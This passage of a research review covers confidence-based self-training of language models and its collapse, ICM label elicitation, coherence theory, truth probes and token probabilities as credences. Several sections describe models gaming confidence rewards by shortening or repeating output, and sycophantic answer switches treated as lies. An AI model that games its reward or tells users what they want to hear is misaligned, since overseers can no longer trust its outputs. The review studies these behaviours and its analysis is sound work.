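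Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train base models on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set and compared the results with ordinary GRPO, which used the correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B, including two tests on computer code, which this training did not cover.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
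| Right answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Replacing the answer key with a majority vote barely lowered mathematics scores. Self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but better on code. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%, but most of that gain can't be new mathematical skill. The untrained model produced repetitive text when given a chat prompt, so the training must largely have taught it to write a usable answer.

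### More confident, but no more accurate

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards, including RENT's and Intuitor's, with rewards for passing real tests. On LiveCodeBench, the model's accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps with the entropy reward, slightly above the 15.4% it reached after 100 steps with the test rewards. Accuracy did not keep improving with any of the confidence rewards, and with self-certainty it fell to 9.3% by step 200.

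The model learned to raise its confidence by writing shorter responses. They shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, depending on the reward, while the version trained on real tests still wrote about 5,300. The shorter responses left out much of the reasoning that hard problems require. In some longer runs, responses instead grew to the maximum length, with almost no uncertainty left.

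Jin and colleagues compared the model's confidence in right and wrong programs after 105 training steps. The confidence rewards had raised confidence about equally for both, so the two groups overlapped more than they did in the model trained on real tests. The training had weakened the link between confidence and correctness that it depended on. Further training on real tests didn't always undo the damage. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with real tests brought accuracy to 15.1%, but after 105 steps they brought it only to 12.0%.

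He et al. found a similar rise and fall in mathematics when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as the answer key, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the main training settings for five confidence rewards, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

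How a model fails depends on the reward formula. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response favours short responses. Rewarding low average entropy per token leads to repetition. If ten tokens each have an entropy of 1, adding 90 fully predictable tokens lowers the average from 1 to 0.1 without improving the answer. Majority voting and self-certainty failed more slowly in these experiments, although self-certainty declined most steeply in Jin and colleagues' main comparison on code.

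### When collapse comes

The number of training problems strongly affects whether the model collapses. With majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it on 512 or more. They suggest that a model can become sure of a few answers through small, local changes, whereas many problems force it to change its general behaviour. This would explain why training directly on a small test set, as Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly did, can look safe. On code, though, a small set may only delay the decline, as Jin and colleagues found when they trained on the 279 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench.

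Training on a small set of problems can raise a model's test scores even when the rewarded answers are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the rewarded answer was wrong on every one, but accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. They think the sharpening carries over to other problems, where the model's confident answers are more often correct.

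They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, training never changed whether the model's most likely answer was right. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

How long training stays stable also depends on the model. With majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and that of Qwen2.5 1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model that had already learned from written reasoning remained stable. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the answer key. With settings chosen to speed up failure, it ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and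 colleagues present the Model Collapse Step as an efficient way to choose a model without an answer key, but the measure as they define it requires one.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. In longer training, rewarding self-certainty failed in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote helped only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, and only on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved for a while on science but collapsed after about 500 steps.

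The difference doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the Llama family. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on solutions that included the reasoning. After that, training the model on its own majority votes improved it substantially. This did not happen when the solutions left out the reasoning. Whether a model can improve from its own votes therefore depends largely on what it has learned beforehand.

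### Two conditions for learning from confidence

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for rewarding low entropy, drawn from work by Agarwal and colleagues. The model must already give good solutions some probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the task.

If the model puts no probability on good solutions, it never produces a right answer that a reward could strengthen. This may be why the same method helps with familiar mathematics and fails on unfamiliar puzzles. If the model does produce right answers but the correlation is missing, training makes those answers rarer, as on problem B. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the model must also be more confident in its good attempts at a question than in its bad ones, not just more confident on easy questions than on hard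 ones.

Both conditions can hold at the start and fail later. Jin and colleagues' model learned something useful in its first training steps, then became equally confident about everything. A developer who checks the correlation only before training may miss this. Successful training of this kind shows that the model's probabilities contained information about the right answers, but they may no longer contain it after the model has learned to maximise them.

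### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also uses a model's probabilities in place of an answer key, but it scores how well a set of answers fits together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a list of claims and search for the true-or-false labels that score best. They keep the model's parameters fixed during the search, so the score can't rise through the model becoming more confident. They train the model on the labels only after the search.

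The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. To compute each probability, the researchers show the model the other claims with their labels as solved examples. The sum is high if each label is easy to predict from the rest.

Logic requires only that the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" get a different label from its reverse, and likewise for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". The score should be highest when both claims are labeled true, because the labels then follow one idea of harmlessness that the model has learned from text.

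Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
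4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. Otherwise accept it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and mostly the 70-billion one for the other tasks. The table shows their accuracy on new examples. The comparison labels are the correct ones, except for chatbot replies, where one human annotator labeled each example.

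| Task | Comparison labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so training on human labels would have limited the model's accuracy. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to whether probabilities track truth, because labels that followed common misconceptions would have scored much lower. However, the model may have seen the questions and answers during pretraining, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check this for Llama.

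They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies and trained a reward model on the labels. They then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM fails when the model is unlikely to label examples by the concept the researchers want. In one test, the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with a better poem. Labels can also be easy to predict for a trivial reason, such as all being "true". Without the penalty for contradictions, ICM almost always produced such labels for the chatbot replies, but rarely for TruthfulQA.

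Bad starting labels did less harm. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search can revise earlier labels. Wen and colleagues also found that labels with the same share of errors, placed at random, gave much worse results, so the accuracy of the labels alone does not explain the method's performance.

### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

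coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM's score differs because the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% are evenly split over four combinations: mustard or another sauce on burgers, with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Someone who guesses each sauce separately would never choose mayonnaise, because every other option is more popular, at 35%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30%, while every other pair is at 17.5%. The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely ones.

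With a minus sign, coherence is also the number of bits needed to describe the answers, using the model as the code. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to stop a method from fitting its examples too closely, and they call such a penalty a regulariser. Qiu and colleagues prove that with N labelled examples, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between accuracy on those examples and accuracy on all the questions is at most

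√((2·bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the gap is at most 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and at most 15 points for a set that takes 20 bits.

The number of bits depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best guarantee comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. This assumes that the text largely agrees with the truth. A false story that runs consistently through the training text can be as coherent as the truth.

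The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another penalty might do better on typical problems. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't compared coherence with other regularisers. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples are available. It is still a conjecture that optimising coherence alone achieves the same result. If true, this would explain how methods without any labels work.

Their experiments are small. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 GSM8K questions and then repeatedly revised its answers, using its answers to other questions as examples. After 40 rounds, its accuracy on those questions rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires an answer key. Early versions of the method sometimes settled on coherent but poor answers. To reduce this, the researchers drew half of the new answers using only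 the original examples.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much seeing solutions to related problems together raised their probabilities. The small model's probabilities were misleading for individual solutions, but still contained information about which solutions supported one another.

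## When a model's internal signals disagree with its output

A model computes its token probabilities from an embedding in its final layer, but earlier layers may contain information about whether an answer is right. Researchers look for this information with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Probes have often classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than the model's own output, which led some researchers to conclude that models lie. Later experiments mostly support explanations that don't involve lying.

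### How a truth probe works

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual method. Researchers collect statements that they can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the embedding of its last token in one layer, since the earlier tokens contain no information about the words that follow them. The probe never receives the text itself. In its simplest form, it turns the embedding h into a number between 0 and 1:

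p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring p close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers then apply the probe to new statements. If w·h + b is −3 for "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", the probe gives the statement a probability of about 0.05.

A probe this simple can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Probes trained on that network's activations had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the original model.

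To compare a probe with a model's output, researchers ask the model a question and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is Sting a police officer?" The model wrongly favors "yes", assigning it 0.70 and "no" 0.20, or 0.78 and 0.22 after dividing by their total. The probe takes the embedding of the question followed by "yes" and correctly gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being true.

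### Do these disagreements mean that models lie?

Two early methods made such disagreements well known. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements. Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, using pairs of a statement and its negation. They required only that the probe's two probabilities add up to about 1 and that neither be close to 0.5. The probe was slightly more accurate than the models' answers.

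If a model's activations mark a statement as false and the model asserts it anyway, it is tempting to call this a lie. Liu and colleagues tested that interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by taking account of how confident the probe and the output were. They divided the probability that each gave to the right answer into thirds:

| | Output confidently wrong | Output uncertain | Output confidently right |
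|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

Only the top left cell, "deception", resembles a lie. Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend anything. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do well on different questions.

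They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), school science questions (SciQ), and true-or-false claims written by volunteers or paid workers online (CREAK). The last column of the table shows a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, in the cases where that average improved on the probe.

| Questions and model | Output | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
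| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements were cases of confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the output was right when the probe was wrong nearly as often as the probe was right when the output was wrong. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors.

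Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with a probability of 0.9, but only 45 of the answers are right. A probe that gives "no" a probability of 0.55 on all of them will be right 55 times. Its accuracy is ten points higher than the output's, even though it doesn't distinguish the questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the others.

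The probes also had an unfair advantage, since they were trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

### What else a probe might detect

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that the probes detected truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with Azaria and Mitchell's statements, then tested them on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three late layers of the model.

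| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the ordinary versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy well below 50% means the probe often classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Its output may have depended mostly on the familiar link between the earth, the sun and orbiting, and little on the "n't".

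Burns and colleagues' method did no better in this test, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 or more and their negated versions 0.04 or less. Detecting negation satisfies both training requirements perfectly, regardless of which sentence is true.

More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and the true ones tend also to be commonly believed or easy to check online. A probe could learn to detect a combination such as "true and commonly believed", rather than truth alone, and still pass every test made from similar statements. It might then fail on questions people can't answer themselves, which are the ones they would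 most like to use it for.

This objection also applies to training without labels. The probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1, just as the probabilities that it is true and that it is false do, so logical consistency can't single out truth.

Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. A probe is likewise trained to extract useful information, whether or not the model uses that information in the same way.

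### Better models, and new failures

Later work has largely answered the objection about negation, at least for simple facts. Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements about six subjects and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They conclude that the failures came from the weaker models rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

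The choice of layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. This again suggests that the model made the difference.

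Bürger and colleagues dealt with negation by separating a sentence's truth from whether it is affirmative or negative. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their classifier used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and was 94% accurate on clear truths and falsehoods. Poulis and colleagues found that this layer is in the middle of a transition. Activations in earlier layers mainly reflect the sentence's form combined with its truth, while those in later layers reflect truth regardless of form.

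Probes still fail when a model has to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained to judge whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France had an AUROC of only 0.57 when tested on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed which direction in the activations best separated true from false.

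The conceptual objection has held up better. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. A model may name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together, and it produces this false answer in much the same way as it produces a fact.

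The researchers blocked information about the person or thing in the question from reaching the end of the prompt. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as driven by a learned association. With Llama 3 8B, standard detection methods had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association. The association-driven errors made up 1,406 of the 8,787 errors and mostly concerned well-known subjects.

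According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), another weakness of a true-or-false probe is that it classifies a statement as true or false to some degree even if the model has no information about it. The paper proposes a probe with a third category for such statements.

### Hidden knowledge or a bad threshold

Many comparisons between probes and outputs use only the model's answer, not the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that this can be misleading. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, using 600 valid conclusions and 600 that contained a single error. The smallest model answered "YES" to all 1,200.

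They then subtracted the score of "NO" from the score of "YES", which gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The difference was always positive but usually larger for valid conclusions. The table compares this difference with a probe.

| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the score difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
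| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

For the smallest model, the best threshold for the score difference between "YES" and "NO" was about 2.93, which means counting an answer as a yes only if "YES" is at least about 19 times as probable as "NO". Using this threshold recovered most of the information that seemed to be missing from the model's answers. Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average score difference close to zero. The 8B model had a different problem, as 113 of its written answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

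A similar bias could explain why the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J were barely better than chance on CREAK. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each set of questions and thought better prompts would probably change the pattern, especially on CREAK.

Part of the probe's success came from plausibility rather than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for a conclusion to follow from, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817. Its AUROC fell to 0.592 for false conclusions that used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, while a probe with access to the premises reached 0.915.

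A bad threshold can't explain every gap. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. This measure only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe still did better than the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability and P(True), by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

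On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling, and therefore semantic confidence, would have missed these answers.

Villuri and colleagues argue that experiments in which a model writes its own answers can't establish hidden knowledge without stricter controls. In their version, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. But their models' wrong answers were often fragments, which is less of a concern when the answer is a person's name. Gekhman and colleagues' results are still good evidence that a model's activations can contain factual information that isn't reflected in its token probabilities, though the amount depends on the model and the task.

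### Forecasts that the model settles early

Forecasting questions let researchers compare a probe with the confidence a model writes out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast. The model usually received several news articles with each question, reasoned in writing, and ended with an answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers collected ten forecasts for each of 302 questions and trained a probe on other forecasts to predict whether the answer would be correct. They also tested two general models, with 2,960 forecasts each.

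| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. The probe was much better calibrated, but its AUROC was the same, so it was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. A developer with past results could probably correct much of the overconfidence without looking inside the model, as with the imaginary inflated model. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked the forecasts better. It ranked them better for GLM-4.7-Flash too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded reasoning that already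 contained a draft answer.

One comparison of probes with token probabilities used 145 competition mathematics problems, with four responses to each. For Qwen3-8B, a probe placed just before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the token probabilities of the whole response. After training designed to improve the model's stated confidence, these rose to 0.929 and 0.865. For the trained model, adjusting its stated confidence using known results gave a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

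To find out when a forecast takes shape, Sarfati and colleagues made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning. On 67% of the 302 questions, this immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. On two other sets of questions, the shares were 64% and 56%. The stated confidence hardly changed either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

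The token probabilities of the model's immediate answer, given without reasoning, also helped predict whether it was right. The model was right 54% of the time in the third of questions where the probabilities were most concentrated on one answer, and 9% of the time in the third where they were most spread out. A chain of thought often hides this uncertainty, so it can be better to read the token probabilities before the reasoning starts, though perhaps not in mathematics.

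### From a gap to a lie

Sarfati and colleagues also call their probes "lie detectors", but their evidence is about influences that the model's written reasoning omits. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases, the written reasoning showed no corresponding change, so it doesn't always reveal what influenced a forecast. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. When the researchers inserted a fake article into 489 prompts, only 12 responses adopted its claims without mentioning it.

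Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes closer to lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then repeated them with a message from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This assumes that the first answer shows what the model believes and that the user's claim didn't persuade it.

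Probes trained on ordinary truths, such as facts and definitions, barely detected these switches (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the switches, detected them well, so the activations did contain the information. Because a truth probe can miss information that the activations contain, its agreement with the output is weak evidence of honesty.

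Ying and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what the probes detect by shifting its activations along the directions the probes had learned. Shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. Shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance, so the model may not rely on that direction when choosing an answer. If it doesn't, a conflict between a general truth probe and the output isn't evidence that the model reached one answer internally and gave another.

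When a probe identifies right answers more accurately than a model's output does, it shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can get more information about those answers from the activations than a particular method of reading the output can. To call this hidden knowledge, researchers must also rule out a badly chosen threshold, poor calibration and cues that merely correlate with truth. To call it a lie, they need evidence that the model used the information the probe detected and chose its words to mislead someone. A truth probe alone can't provide that evidence.

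## Token probabilities as degrees of belief

A more direct approach than probing a model's internals for beliefs is to ask it a yes-or-no question and treat the probability of "yes" as the strength of its belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence, and measure it from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Token probabilities use the same scale, but they apply to pieces of text rather than to propositions. Treating a token probability as a credence therefore needs justification, and the resulting numbers must also behave as credences should.

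### The probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition of credence that needs only token probabilities. A researcher asks the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. The researcher then adds up the probabilities of all replies that assent and, separately, of all replies that dissent:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

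Hofweber and colleagues call this link the Minimal Assent Connection. Suppose p is the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a model gives its possible replies these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.13 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "Not at all" | 0.02 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
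| Replies that avoid the question | 0.10 |

The probability of "Yes" alone is too low to be the model's credence, because the model can agree in other words. The total probability of assent, 0.60, is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that don't answer the question. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75, the total probability of replies that do answer it, gives a credence of 0.80. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest an approximation that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gives 0.79 here.

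The calculation closely resembles P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues used to predict whether an answer was right. The new claim is that the number measures how strongly the model believes p, if it has beliefs. Strength of belief is different from a belief about a chance, since someone can be completely sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

The definition leaves out "I am quite sure" and other replies about the model's own certainty. A model should say that it is certain only if its credence is high, and researchers couldn't check this independently if they used those same replies to measure the credence. The definition also covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, the belief that a model shows in its answers. It fails for a model that can lie, and presumably for one playing a pupil who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

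### Which models could have beliefs

Anyone can compute the assent ratio for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues treat it as a strength of belief only in some, because beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness. If you can't cook, imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant isn't a mistake, but believing it is. In a base model, an internal state does its job if it helps to predict text. The model may contain an accurate picture of the world, but a false one would do the job better if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models don't generally have beliefs, even if they represent the world.

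Post-training that rewards true answers can make truth part of what a model's internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a gap here, since people reward the answers they believe to be true, which may be false. Truth might also play this role in models that receive images from a camera, or in models whose developers deliberately select true text for training. Training on text that merely happens to be true isn't enough.

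Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. In their view, the goal of training doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, for example, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues' argument is harder to dismiss, because they accept that a base model may track the truth and question only what its internal states are for. But if human beliefs can have truth as their standard even though evolution favoured only reproduction, it is unclear why training a model to predict the next token should prevent its internal states from having the same standard.

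On this account, base models have no beliefs for their probabilities to measure, even though those probabilities often match the models' accuracy. Chat models may have beliefs, but post-training often inflates their probabilities, by an amount that depends partly on the developer's settings. If such a setting can raise the probability of "yes", the definition doesn't settle whether the model has become more convinced or the ratio measures something besides conviction.

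A bias towards one word has a similar effect. The smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' logic test always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", so its credence in every conclusion would be above 0.5. But the threshold that best separated valid from invalid conclusions was a credence of about 0.95. A researcher who took a credence of 0.9 at face value would see a firm belief in the conclusion, even though 0.9 is below the threshold and so, if anything, points to "no".

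### What researchers mean and what they can measure

Keeling and Street (2024) considered and rejected almost the same formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally, that it is plausible that models have credences, and that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

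Keeling and Street think that a researcher who calls a model 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is probably not using shorthand for a token probability, because the claim is about a film and not about which word comes next. The researcher might only want a useful score, where answers scored at 75% are right 75% of the time. But many developers say they want models that are honest about their own confidence, and some warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to report.

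If models have no credences, such statements are all false when taken literally. For example, credences might explain how a model can find its way through a simulated environment using written commands and then describe the layout. Keeling and Street point out that statistical patterns learned from text might explain this too. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. And a belief-like state needn't come in degrees. They therefore consider the evidence inconclusive.

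Their doubts about measurement apply to each of the usual methods. If a model writes "75%", that number is one draw from a distribution, and another run might produce "90%". Repeating the question would show the distribution, but asking the model for its confidence would then be a form of sampling.

The share of each answer in a sample depends on settings that the user chooses, and so does the assent ratio. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a credence of 0.80 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. This settles which number to use, but they see no established reason why the shares should match a credence. The two can differ widely, as with the biased coin, where the best guesser always answers "heads" without being certain of it.

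Reading token probabilities as degrees of belief requires a way to get from the probability of a piece of text to a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street consider adding the probabilities of "yes" and other ways of agreeing, then dividing by the total probability of agreement and disagreement, as Hofweber and colleagues do. Keeling and Street reject this measure because it omits "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which also express attitudes to the proposition. Suppose a model replies "Probably" with a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" with 0.05, and never replies "No". The formula gives it a credence of 1, although it almost always hedges. Including the hedges would mean combining, say, a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" on one scale, and there is no obvious way to do that.

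A model may also give "yes" a different probability after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" than after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. A researcher could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want a reason to think that the average is the model's credence.

These objections are strongest against the formula as an exact definition. A rough measure of belief can be useful even if it handles some cases badly, as questionnaires do with people, provided its results are consistent with each other and help predict what the model does.

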